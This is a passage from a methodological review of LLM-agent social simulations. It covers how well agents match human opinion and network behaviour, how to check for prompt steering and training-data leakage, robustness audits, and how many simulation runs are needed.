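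The researcher could fairly easily add people by showing 600 residents posts about the charge, with a random half seeing posts that average 20 on the opinion scale and the other half seeing posts that average 80. If the residents' own answers then average 48 and 54, the slope is 6/60 = 0.10. If agents shown the same posts average 47 and 65, their slope is 0.30, so they are three times as easily swayed. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the residents' slope would be about 0.07, which is small enough to detect that difference.

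### Friends, beliefs and sharing

The network determines whose posts each agent reads, and the effect of those posts also depends on what agents pass on. LLMs have shown weaknesses in both respects.

In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) compared LLMs with the participants in three online surveys about misinformation: 486 Americans on health, 377 Americans on climate change and 708 South Koreans on politics during the pandemic. The participants had rated how accurate they thought false claims were, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing they were to share them. The models received each participant's demographics, attitudes and habits, and information about the people the participant talks to.

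| | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of belief with sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of belief with sharing, LLMs | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variance in belief explained by the profile, people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variance in belief explained by the profile, LLMs | 83% | 76% | 74% |

People sometimes share a claim because it is funny or outrageous, or because it suits their side, but the simulated respondents shared almost only what they believed. In a simulated debate, a correction would therefore stop a false rumour about the charge too easily, because agents would stop sharing the rumour once they no longer believed it.

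The models' answers also depended little on the network information. When Choi and colleagues removed it from the statistical model that predicted people's answers, the predictions got noticeably worse. Removing it made almost no difference to predictions of the LLMs' answers, which relied almost entirely on attitudes such as trust in science. This is consistent with Yang's finding that agents react to opinions they are shown, because Choi and colleagues described a respondent's contacts in a profile and asked one question at a time, so no agent heard from those contacts. But a researcher can't assume that mentioning opponents of the charge in an agent's persona will make it behave like someone surrounded by them.

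Some researchers let an LLM create the network too. *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks but Overestimate Political Homophily* found that the results resembled real networks most closely when the model chose contacts for one persona at a time. But the models also overstated how often people connect with others who share their politics. Agents in such a network would hear too little disagreement, so an echo chamber in the simulation might come from how the model drew the connections. If the city has data on who talks to whom, the researcher should use it.

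### Repeating a group experiment, then predicting a new one

Published experiments on groups provide human data about interaction without the cost of a new panel. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, proposed first finding the simplest agent design that reproduces their results, then using it to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

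The first target was a study of punishment. An observer watches one player refuse to share $10 with another and may pay $2 to have $6 taken from the selfish player. A newcomer then decides how much money to entrust to the observer. In the human study, newcomers trusted observers who had punished, and those observers did return more money.

GPT-4o agents without personas punished every time. Some agents with personas didn't, but newcomers trusted punishers and non-punishers equally. Newcomers trusted punishers more only after Cross and colleagues also prompted agents to think about what kind of person their partner was. The agents then sent punishers 50 percent of their money and non-punishers 41 percent, compared with 62 and 45 percent among people, so the effect was only a little over half the size. The amounts sent also varied far less among agents, with a standard deviation of 13 to 16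 points, against 37 to 38 for people.

The second target was a game in which groups of four decide how much to contribute to a common fund. In one version, players could gossip about one another to future partners, and in another, they could also vote to exclude someone. The agent design from the punishment study reproduced three of six patterns in the human results. Prompting the agents to consider their best long-term strategy raised this to five, but prompting them to consider their emotions did not help. The agents still failed to reproduce one pattern. When players could gossip but not exclude anyone, people's contributions fell over time, while the agents' stayed level.

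The five successes mostly reflect calibration, because Cross and colleagues added the strategy prompt after seeing what the agents got wrong. It is more impressive that agents with the new prompt still reproduced the punishment results. However, the standard for success was low, since an effect of any size counted if it was statistically significant and in the right direction.

The second stage produced testable predictions. When punishment was secret, 49 percent of agents punished, compared with 65 percent when others would learn of it. Letting groups talk before each round raised contributions by about 7 percent. Cross and colleagues left testing with human participants to later work, so these numbers are still hypotheses. The same approach would suit the congestion charge. Researchers would reproduce an existing experiment on political discussion, predict the effect of a local forum, and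 then hold the forum to check the prediction.

### Comparing a simulation with platform records

Social media records show real interaction minute by minute but rarely include private opinions. In *POSIM*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) simulated three controversies on Weibo, the Chinese social network, with between 1,530 and 1,987 agents modelled on actual users. The controversies concerned a public figure's luxury earrings, a harassment case at a university library and a restaurant chain's use of prepared food.

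POSIM's agents update their beliefs, form desires and plan actions in separate LLM calls. A scheduling formula decides how many of them act in each ten-minute step. Its activity rate jumps after each outside event or agent action and then decays:

activity rate = background rate + sum of the decaying boosts from earlier events and actions

In the earring case, the correlation between simulated and real activity over time was 0.809. A rule-based model with no LLM reached 0.808. When Zhang and colleagues kept the LLM agents but replaced the scheduler with a constant level of activity, the correlation fell to 0.235. The match therefore came almost entirely from the scheduler, which was programmed with the timing of the outside events. The match is hardly evidence about influence, because an agent's action raises overall activity by the same formula whatever the agent writes.

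The LLM agents did improve other measures. In the earring case, the similarity between the simulated and real interaction networks was 0.90, compared with 0.48 for the rule-based model, and the mix of posts, comments and reposts was also closer to the real one. The LLM version's lead on activity was somewhat larger in the other two cases than in the earring case, at 0.75 against 0.68 and 0.73 against 0.66. But Zhang and colleagues set the scheduler's parameters through repeated experiments and manual checks, using the same values for all three controversies. They don't report holding any controversy out of this process. Fitting the parameters to two cases and predicting the third would have been a stronger test.

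They also used POSIM to compare ways of calming a controversy. Giving every agent an empathetic outlook raised the share of negative emotion from 84 to 88 percent, which they call an "empathy paradox". Emotional contagion is an assumption of the simulation, which moves each agent's emotions towards the average of its neighbours', much like DeGroot's rule for opinions. The paradox might still be real, but the Weibo records can't confirm it because they contain no comparison between users who received such an intervention and users who didn't.

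Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) better separated calibration from testing in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, which simulated the technology section of Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit. They used ten 30-day periods of real activity to set the population's size and turnover, then compared 30 simulated months with 30 other real months.

| | Simulation | Voat |
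|---|---|---|
| Users per month | 610 | 591 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Share of connections held by the top 1% of users | 7% | 20% |
| Share of connected users in the central core | 20% | 5% |
| Pairs of users who interacted repeatedly | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Average toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The simulation matched Voat's numbers of users and opening posts well, but the calibration had largely set those numbers. Almost every simulated topic had a counterpart on Voat, which is less surprising given that the agents shared links from the forum's archive and had matching interests in their personas. The simulation reproduced the structure of the conversations much less accurately. A small core of users dominated Voat, while the simulation spread interactions among many more agents. Repeated contact was also rarer in the simulation, which matters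 for opinion change because people often need to hear an argument several times from someone they know before it affects them.

The agents' design probably explains much of this. They had no memory of their own and saw at most three earlier items in a thread. Tomašević and colleagues found that agents' wording became more alike during an exchange, but the similarity faded over those three turns. Threads also did not grow more hostile as they went on, after accounting for the difference between opening posts and comments. Such an agent can react to a neighbour but can't be gradually persuaded by one. Tomašević and colleagues suggest adding memory and checking whether the same measures improve.

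Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, compared 7.7 million posts and comments from Chirper.ai with 16 million posts from Mastodon, whose users are mostly human. On Chirper.ai, people create LLM agents that then post, comment and follow one another unaided. About 31 percent of the agents' posts and comments mentioned another account, compared with 3 percent of posts on Mastodon. However, some 233,000 of the agents' mentions pointed to accounts outside the collected data, and 99.8 percent of these named an account that didn't exist. Counting every mention in a simulation as contact between two agents would greatly overstate how connected the agents were.

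Agents' abusive comments were also more than eight times as common under abusive posts as under other posts. This may reflect influence, or some agents may seek out such posts. Zhu and colleagues do not report an equivalent figure for people in their main findings. Chirper's agents were not meant to represent Mastodon's users, and the two groups differ in language, interests and the design of their sites. To find out whether agents copy hostility more than people do, a researcher would have to show both groups the same posts.

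## Ruling out results produced by the prompt or the training data

Suppose the 100 agents split into two hostile camps over the congestion charge, and the researcher concludes that online debate polarises the city. If the prompt told the agents to distrust anyone who disagreed with them, the split mainly shows that the LLM follows instructions. Even with a neutral prompt, if the simulation resembles published studies of polarisation, the model may reproduce their results from its training data. This is called data leakage, and it makes known results look like new findings. Comparing the outcome with human data may not expose either problem, because the published results usually came from people too.

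### An audit of 576 simulations

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, looked for both problems in 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. They judged each study by six principles, whose initials form the name PIMMUR:

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | 85.4% |
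| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researcher compares the results with human data, not just with a theory | 36.1% |

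The percentages exclude studies that reported too little to judge. Zhou and colleagues treat the percentages as upper limits, because the unreported prompts may well contain further faults.

Of the 576 studies, 91.1 percent broke at least one principle and only 14, or 2.4 percent, met all six. The remaining 6.5 percent had no confirmed fault but left out some of the necessary information. The failure rate is high partly because a study has to meet all six principles. If meeting one principle were independent of meeting the others, the shares in the table would imply that only about 4 percent of studies met all six, and that about 6 percent met the last three.

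A result can still be right if the simulation breaks a principle. The principles apply to claims about human society, and a researcher may build in a human trait to study its consequences. For example, a researcher studying how stubborn residents debate can tell the agents to be stubborn, but can't then use the simulation to show that debate makes residents stubborn.

Zhou and colleagues tested Unawareness by giving six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from each study and asking them to infer its purpose. The models were right in 65.2 percent of cases. They recognised about 84 percent of strategic games and 70 percent of studies of opinion and information.

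In an earlier pilot, older models such as GPT-4o recognised 50.8 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models are less suitable for repeating these experiments. That may be true, but the pilot covered a different set of 39 papers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Giving the same prompts to old and new models would settle the question.

The same six models also checked the instructions for steering and flagged 50.6 percent of them. This figure is rougher, as GPT-5.6-Terra flagged 72 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27 percent. On 33 simulations that people also checked, agreement between model and human averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often flagged personality traits in a persona as steering, but the human reviewers considered them a legitimate way to make agents differ.

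### Five results, run again

Zhou and colleagues then repeated five simulations, using both the original design and one that followed their principles. They chose studies that had released complete code, claimed human-like behaviour and broke either the Minimal-Control or the Unawareness principle. Because the five are not a random sample, they can't show how many of the other results would change.

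In a simulation of fake news by Liu and co-authors (2024), two of 30 agents start with a false story, and the agents discuss it for 20 rounds. In the original prompt, agents are told that humans often show confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs, and that they should do the same. Removing this instruction reduced the share of agents who believed the story at the end from 56.1 to 32.8 percent, a drop of 23.3 points (95 percent interval 11.5 to 35.1). Each percentage comes from 18 runs, which used only six stories. Agents without the instruction behaved more like agents told to do the opposite than like the original ones.

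Cisneros-Velarde (2024) tested social balance theory, which holds that relationships settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Three agents were told who liked whom and asked whether their new opinions of one another would be positive or negative. They frequently named the theory in their reasoning. In a new design, the agents had personalities, worked out the relationships from conversation and described their feelings in their own words. With these changes, the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 percent.

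Zhou and colleagues overstate the drop when they write that balance "vanishes". If the two members of each pair must feel the same way about each other, only 5 of the 64 possible patterns are balanced, so random opinions would produce balance about 8 percent of the time. The new design also used a program to classify the agents' descriptions as positive or negative, and this change in measurement may explain part of the drop. When Zhou and colleagues introduced the changes separately, hiding the clues to the theory lowered balance by 26 points, adding personalities lowered it by 14, and letting the agents talk made almost no difference.

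In the telephone game of Liu and co-authors (2025), a message passes along a chain of 15 agents, each told to relay it "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from its original meaning faster. Zhou and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these agents and others told to be as *inaccurate* as possible, but the p-value of 0.079 is poor evidence that the two groups behaved alike.

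Cho and co-authors (2025) studied the herd effect by telling an agent how many others had chosen each answer to a question. In the new version, the agent had to learn the others' views by talking to them, and it changed its answer less often. The odds of changing were 1.54 times as high under the original design, which is roughly the difference there would be if 40 percent of agents changed under the original design and 30 percent under the new one.

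The fifth result, from De Marzo and co-authors (2023), held up. Their agents joined a network one at a time and chose friends after seeing how many friends everyone already had. A few agents became very popular while most had few connections. Zhou and colleagues hid the numbers and had each newcomer chat with every existing member before choosing friends, and the same pattern appeared. The power-law exponent, a standard measure of the pattern's shape, was 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the new one, a difference well within the margin of error. With only 300 agents, however, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

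### Which design is closer to people?

The reproductions show that four of the five results depended on the design. It is also fair to reject the claim that confirmation bias "emerges" among agents told to display it. But Zhou and colleagues compared the two designs with each other, not with human participants, so their comparison can't show which is more realistic.

Removing the instruction may have made the fake-news simulation less realistic by making the agents too sceptical. Without it, agents often used the model's own knowledge to reject false scientific stories, and almost all runs with such stories ended in universal disbelief within five rounds. Real people believe some false stories and show confirmation bias, and the instruction was a crude way to reproduce this. A researcher could check whether the agents are now too sceptical by showing people the same stories and counting how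 many believe them.

Some evidence favours the new design for the telephone game. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a series of classic memory tests in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*. The models remembered more than people did, even when told to imitate them. A chain that loses more of the message is therefore probably closer to a human chain, although agents and people may forget different parts.

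How to make the herd experiment realistic depends on the setting. Residents at a public meeting have to infer what others think from what they say, while users of a social network can see that a post has 400 likes. A researcher simulating the congestion charge debate on a social network should show the agents the same counts that users see, even if this makes the experiment easier to recognise.

The reproductions also used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, while the recognition test used models from 2026, so the reproductions can't show whether better recognition makes newer models behave differently.

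### Did the agents form a convention or remember one?

The best-known dispute about data leakage concerns the naming game, a standard experiment on how groups settle on a shared word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran it with 24 agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024). The program pairs two agents at random, and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five interactions, and the program shuffles the list of letters every time. The prompt never mentions a larger group, yet with each of the four models tested, the whole population settled on a single letter.

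Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no clear preference. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third interaction, agents chose M 56.3 percent of the time, and M became the stronger convention. A committed group that always used the other letter could overturn an established convention, but the size it needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 percent.

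Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may have known the answer already. They showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew to repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. The outcome would look the same whether the agents were coordinating as people do or reproducing what they had read about people coordinating. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the program discards an agent's other words after a match, which makes another match on the same word more likely.

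*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery et al., 2025) defends the discarding rule as a standard part of the naming game. Agreement within pairs doesn't guarantee agreement across the population. If one pair settles on F and another on J, a common letter can become harder to reach.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also note that every model, when asked directly, said it faced a single opponent. The models recommended sticking with the first successful letter, which would have prevented the population from converging. Textbook knowledge also would not explain why some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned an established letter when no minority was pushing for another. The researchers concede that leakage may spoil other experiments. In their informal tests of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can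 reject the offer, most models said they had based their choices on published research.

The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were reciting a known result. The training data could still have influenced them more generally, because agents that run on the same model share its learned preferences. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, for example, they overwhelmingly chose A before they had interacted with anyone, and A always won.

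There is less disagreement about whether the result applies to people. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat the agents as stand-ins for human participants, and they suspect that some of the biases are specific to LLMs. Researchers studying groups of AI agents can accept the result without settling where the preferences came from, but researchers simulating a city have to settle that first, because residents don't all share one model's preferences for certain letters.

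### Evidence that could separate recall from interaction

One useful test compares groups with single agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) later repeated the naming game with pairs of words. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents chose "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents chose "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences. A memorised result could hardly explain this, so interaction must have contributed something, whether or not it resembles human interaction.

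Another test changes a game's rules so that the famous result no longer makes sense. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) proposed a test with unfamiliar games, and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran a version of it with 12 open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the ordinary ultimatum game, a player who rejects an offer receives nothing, and people tend to reject offers below about a third of the 100 points. In the altered game, a player who rejects an offer receives 40 points, so anyone who wants the most points should reject every offer below 40.

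Only the model trained to reason moved its threshold to 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the familiar human threshold better than the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. This fits neither the new payoffs nor the textbook result, so a model that ignores new payoffs may be failing to interpret them rather than reproducing a memorized experiment.

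Bin Tareaf found a clearer sign of recall in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the ordinary game, people often stop cooperating in the last round, when their partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but still betrayed its partner in 32 percent of final rounds.

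Bin Tareaf's naming game shows how easily a researcher can misdiagnose leakage. In five models, the agents agreed on the first listed name in each of the first 20 interactions, and he at first concluded that they were retrieving a convention rather than negotiating one. But every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program had counted unreadable replies as votes for the first name. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent and changed how the program handled unreadable replies, the agents in those five models still converged, but took between 75 and 129 interactions. They had previously taken 50, the earliest point at which the program could detect a convention. The agents shared a preference for a particular name, but they also negotiated to some extent.

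In none of Bin Tareaf's tests did a model's ability to name an experiment predict how its agents behaved. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in simulations of 30 social experiments based on classic human studies. The best model scored 0.847 for getting the direction of the effects right when it predicted them, but 0.453 when its agents acted them out. Recognition is therefore a reason to investigate a result, but it doesn't prove that the model copied it.

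A researcher can learn more by changing the supposed cause, as Liu and colleagues did in the matched runs described earlier. If agents in the congestion charge debate polarise because they read hostile posts, replacing those posts with neutral ones should make them polarise less. If they polarise just as much, the personas or patterns the model learned in training are more likely causes.

### Checks to run

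The easiest check is to show the model the exact prompts from the simulation and ask it to guess the study's purpose. The researcher should do this in a separate session so that the question doesn't affect the agents. An open question such as "What might this be for?" is better than asking whether the prompt resembles a known theory, which suggests that it does. The researcher should also ask the model to predict the result. Recall remains a possible explanation if the agents produce the predicted result, but the prediction can't explain a different one.

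The agents' stated reasons may also suggest that a model recognises the experiment. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a simulation of an asset market, searched 1,800 explanations from each model for names and phrases linked to the original human experiment. Agents running on o3 mentioned one of its researchers, Hommes, as well as "previous experiments". Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash used none of the listed phrases, yet that model could describe the main findings when asked. The absence of these phrases therefore doesn't show that a model is unaware of the experiment.

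To check for steering, the researcher can go through the prompt and identify sentences the simulation could run without. An instruction to answer in a certain format has to stay, but one to "stick firmly to your views" can be removed, so the researcher should run the simulation with it, without it and with its opposite. Suppose the gap between drivers and cyclists grows by 20 points with the instruction, grows by 5 without it and shrinks by 10 when the prompt asks agents to keep an open mind. The instruction then accounts for 15 of the 20 points. If human data show that residents are that stubborn, the researcher can keep the instruction but should report stubbornness as an assumption, not a finding.

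Disguising the scenario can make it harder for the model to recognise. The researcher might remove words such as "polarisation", ask agents to describe their opinions instead of asking whether they are "positive or negative", and let agents discover one another's views through their posts. The researcher should then repeat the recognition test, because the disguise may not have worked. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that changing the labels can hide the structure of a well-known game. In opinion research, disguise can also change which opinions are relevant. Calling the congestion charge a "harbour fee" might hide the study's purpose, but residents have opinions about cars and buses that they don't have about harbours.

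Zhou and colleagues also suggest using models trained only on old texts. Talkie-13B's training data, for example, stops at 1930, so it can't include reports of later experiments. The model might be useful for testing a general theory of conformity, but it would have little information about modern commuters.

New payoffs or topics provide a stronger test, because they can make the familiar answer wrong. The fresh survey questions described earlier apply the same idea to individual opinions. For the debate, the researcher could describe a charge that costs a daily driver €40 a month but pays every household €60 from the revenue. If the driver agents still complain that they can't afford it, they may be repeating a standard argument about congestion charges without considering the refund. But real drivers might also ignore the refund, or doubt that the council would pay it, so the researcher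 should ask a sample of residents who drive about the same scheme before calling the agents' reaction an artefact.

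## Checking that the result survives small changes and can be reproduced

A researcher who finds that debate raises support for the congestion charge needs to check three things separately before publishing: whether the same code gives the same result again, whether the finding survives reasonable changes to the design, and whether it agrees with data from people. A simulation can give reproducible results that survive design changes but still disagree with the data from people.

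### Consistent but wrong

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr showed how this happens with a survey on plant-based alternatives to meat, described in *Consistently Wrong* (2026) on their research network's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break. They ran the survey in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples through Prolific and generated 21 synthetic ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, totaling 11,648 observations on 123 variables.

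When one prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, the average pass rate for consistency between waves was 0.59. Building the respondents one after another raised it to 0.75. Creating a varied set of personas and then expanding it into a larger sample raised it to 0.86, almost matching the 0.87 for the human samples. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions.

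The human samples came from an online panel, so they are an imperfect benchmark. But they agreed with one another far better than the synthetic samples agreed with them, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Demographics and broad preferences repeated well, while product perceptions and the relationships between variables were much less stable. A simulation may therefore produce the same overall support for the charge every week but a different relationship between support and income each time.

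### The same persona in three layouts

These synthetic respondents answered alone, but when agents interact, a small difference in one agent's reply can change what the others do next. Ye and colleagues call this a "butterfly effect" and tested for it in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the echo chamber described earlier.

The game lasts ten rounds. In each round, the agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Ye and colleagues gave every agent the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, but wrote it as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. They ran each version 30 times.

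In October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, published a fuller analysis of both experiments. The table shows how far the layout alone moved the cooperation rate:

| Model | May paper | October paper |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 76 points | 75.2 points |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | about 77 points | 77.7 points |
| gemini-2.5-flash | about 36 points | 36.0 points |
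| deepseek-v3.2 | about 1 point | 7.7 points |

The October figures show the largest difference between any two layouts, which may explain why DeepSeek's figure went up. With gpt-5.2, agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when the persona was a paragraph and 23.0 percent when it was a bullet list. Two studies that each used only one of these layouts could reach opposite conclusions about whether LLM agents cooperate. Changing the format of the agents' memory mattered much less, usually shifting cooperation by less than 10 points.

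Testing agents one at a time would have understated the effect of formatting. Switching from a paragraph to a bullet list changed gpt-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programmed opponents, and by 75 points when two LLM agents played each other. Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek.

### An audit that changed between May and October

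In the May paper's echo chamber, where the agents' opinions were frozen, the share of interactions between agents on the same side depended on the initial sorting of like-minded agents and on who held the best-connected positions. The share was 76 percent when supporters of regulation held those positions and 69 percent when opponents did. Doubling the feed raised it from 54.2 to 56.8 percent. The length of the agents' memory and how often they were active had no significant effect.

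In the October results, feed size no longer had a significant effect with gpt-5.2, while changing the agents' activity rate changed the same-side share by 3.2 points. Activity mattered in all four models and memory length in three. In October, Ye and colleagues compared versions on the same random seeds, which can reveal smaller effects but wouldn't explain why the effect of feed size disappeared. In May, they had not adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons, so some of those findings may have been due to chance. Even an audit with 30 runs per version can therefore be wrong about which settings matter.

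The October paper also tested whether the layout of the biographies affected the echo chamber. With gpt-5.2, changing bullet points to prose moved the same-side share by 5.1 points, not far short of the 8-point gap between the least sorted network and the next one in May. The agents chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, under both layouts 99.7 percent of the time, but the same target only 55.1 percent. A researcher who checked only how often the agents posted and replied would have missed the change.

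### Choosing what to vary

Ye and colleagues organise these tests in a scheme called TRAILS, short for Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations. It separates changes to the design, at three levels, from changes that only present the same design differently. For the debate about the charge, they might look like this:

| Kind of change | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design: agent | Model, persona, beliefs, memory | Agents remember four rounds instead of two |
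| Design: interaction | Who acts when, what they can do, how an intervention works | Half the agents are active each round instead of a third |
| Design: whole system | Network, feed, size and mix of the population | More links between suburb and centre |
| Presentation | Layout, wording, order of instructions, format of the history | The persona is a list instead of a paragraph |

Researchers can't test every design choice. Ye and colleagues advise starting with those most closely tied to the claimed mechanism, trying more than two versions of each, and using several model families before making claims about "LLM agents" in general.

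Their Social Simulation Audit Card turns this into five steps. The researcher states the claim, then lists the changes to test and marks each one as either a meaningful social condition or a mere detail of implementation. Before seeing any results, the researcher fixes the alternatives, the number of runs and the criterion for saying that the claim survived. The fourth step is to report the size and uncertainty of every effect, and the last is to choose one of four verdicts. If the claim is that debate raises support for the charge by at least five points, the verdicts would mean:

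- Robust: the rise stays above five points in every version tested.
- Scope-limited: the rise depends on a meaningful condition, such as suburban and central residents following one another.
- Implementation-sensitive: the rise disappears when the personas become bullet lists.
- Inconclusive: the results are too uncertain to tell.

By this standard, Ye and colleagues classify a claim of stable cooperation in their own game as implementation-sensitive, and the presence of an echo chamber as scope-limited. They also warn that a statistically insignificant change doesn't prove robustness, since a small audit may fail to detect a large effect.

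Ye and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that all empirical methods are sensitive to the researcher's choices. They agree, but reply that other fields have developed ways to handle this, such as held-out test data in machine learning, and that LLM simulations need their own. The second is that agents aren't human, which they answer by pointing to the policy uses discussed earlier. The third is that full audits cost too much. They reply that exploratory work needs only a light audit, and that a small team can concentrate on the most likely problems and report what it didn't test. That works for exploration, but it implies that a small team that can't afford a full audit shouldn't make claims meant to advise a city council, which is probably right.

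### Settings that depend on one another

Testing one change at a time can miss how changes interact. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* randomly varied seven choices across 595 simulated social networks: the number of agents, the base model, the shape of the network, whether like-minded agents started close together, whether agents saw their own survey answers, whether a biased news account was present, and the mix of personalities.

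The base model had the largest effect on how far the agents moved towards or away from consensus. Agreement fell in 83 percent of the runs with Minitaur, a Llama-based model, but in only 36 percent with Gemma. Even so, the choice of model accounted for 9 percent of the variation in this outcome. Most of the rest came from chance and from combinations of settings.

Showing agents their own survey answers, for example, almost stopped the loss of consensus among Qwen agents but made no difference to Minitaur agents. It also made agents who changed their minds more likely to join the majority, but only in populations of 1,024 or more. A researcher who tested this setting with 64 Minitaur agents could wrongly conclude that it was harmless. The biased news account had no measurable effect on opinions, although it was the best-connected account in the network. A single account may have been too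 weak a signal, so this doesn't show that news is unimportant in such simulations.

All four models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the opinion measures had no human benchmark. The Cookbook can therefore help researchers decide what to test, but not which setting is most realistic.

### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs depends on how much the outcome varies between them. Suppose the final level of support for the charge has a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, and the researcher wants to know its average to within 3 points either way, with 95 percent confidence. Then

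number of runs = (1.96 × standard deviation / margin)² = (1.96 × 12 / 3)² ≈ 62

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. With only a few runs, the multiplier has to be larger than 1.96, because the standard deviation is itself uncertain:

| Runs | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30 |
| 10 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 4.5 |
| 62 | 3.0 |
| 246 | 1.5 |

Researchers often use far fewer than 62 runs. Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs per opinion scenario, but ran each economic index forecast only once because repeating it would have cost too much. They disclose this, but readers can't tell how much a second run of a forecast would have differed from the first.

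A pilot gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If ten pilot runs give a standard deviation of 12 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 22, which would require between about 30 and 205 runs. It is therefore sensible to recalculate the number of runs needed as more results come in, using only their spread and not whether they support the hypothesis.

Adding agents to a run is no substitute for adding runs, because agents in the same run read the same posts. One persuasive post in the second round may sway dozens of them. Twenty runs with 100 agents each produce 2,000 final opinions, and if 62 percent of them favour the charge, the usual survey formula gives a margin of error of 2.1 points. That formula assumes that each opinion is independent. The correct margin, based on 20 runs, is 5.6 points. If the 100 agents had made up their minds independently,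 support would have varied between runs with a standard deviation of at most about 5 points. The actual standard deviation was 12 points, which shows that opinions within a run are correlated.

The average across runs can also mislead. If half the runs end at 40 percent support and half at 80, the average of 60 describes none of them. A plot of every run's result would show the split.

To measure the difference between two versions, such as short and long feeds, to within 3 points, the researcher needs about 123 runs of each. Using the same seeds for both versions can reduce the number of runs needed, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains for simulations that a seed reproduces exactly. If the results of paired runs correlate at 0.5, about 62 pairs are enough. But with a hosted LLM, the seed may fix the network and the order in which agents act but not what they write,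 so the correlation could be close to zero. The researcher should measure the correlation in the pilot.

Outcomes with only two possible values also need many runs. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues, in which agents settle on one of two letters, and ran each version 20 times. The agents chose M in 7 of the 20 baseline runs (35 percent), with a 95 percent interval of 18 to 57 percent. Because that interval includes 50 percent, the runs couldn't show which letter the agents favoured.

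Researchers who can afford only a few LLM runs may have to limit their claims. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues used a rule-based version of their simulation for statistical results and the LLM version mainly to examine the agents' reasoning.

### When the model changes or disappears

Even with the same seed and prompts, an LLM may produce different text, including when the program always picks the most likely word. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests the machine processes together. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the debate may follow a different path. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that getting exactly the same text requires processing one prompt at a time,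 which is slow. Most studies don't need identical text, only the same spread of results across runs.

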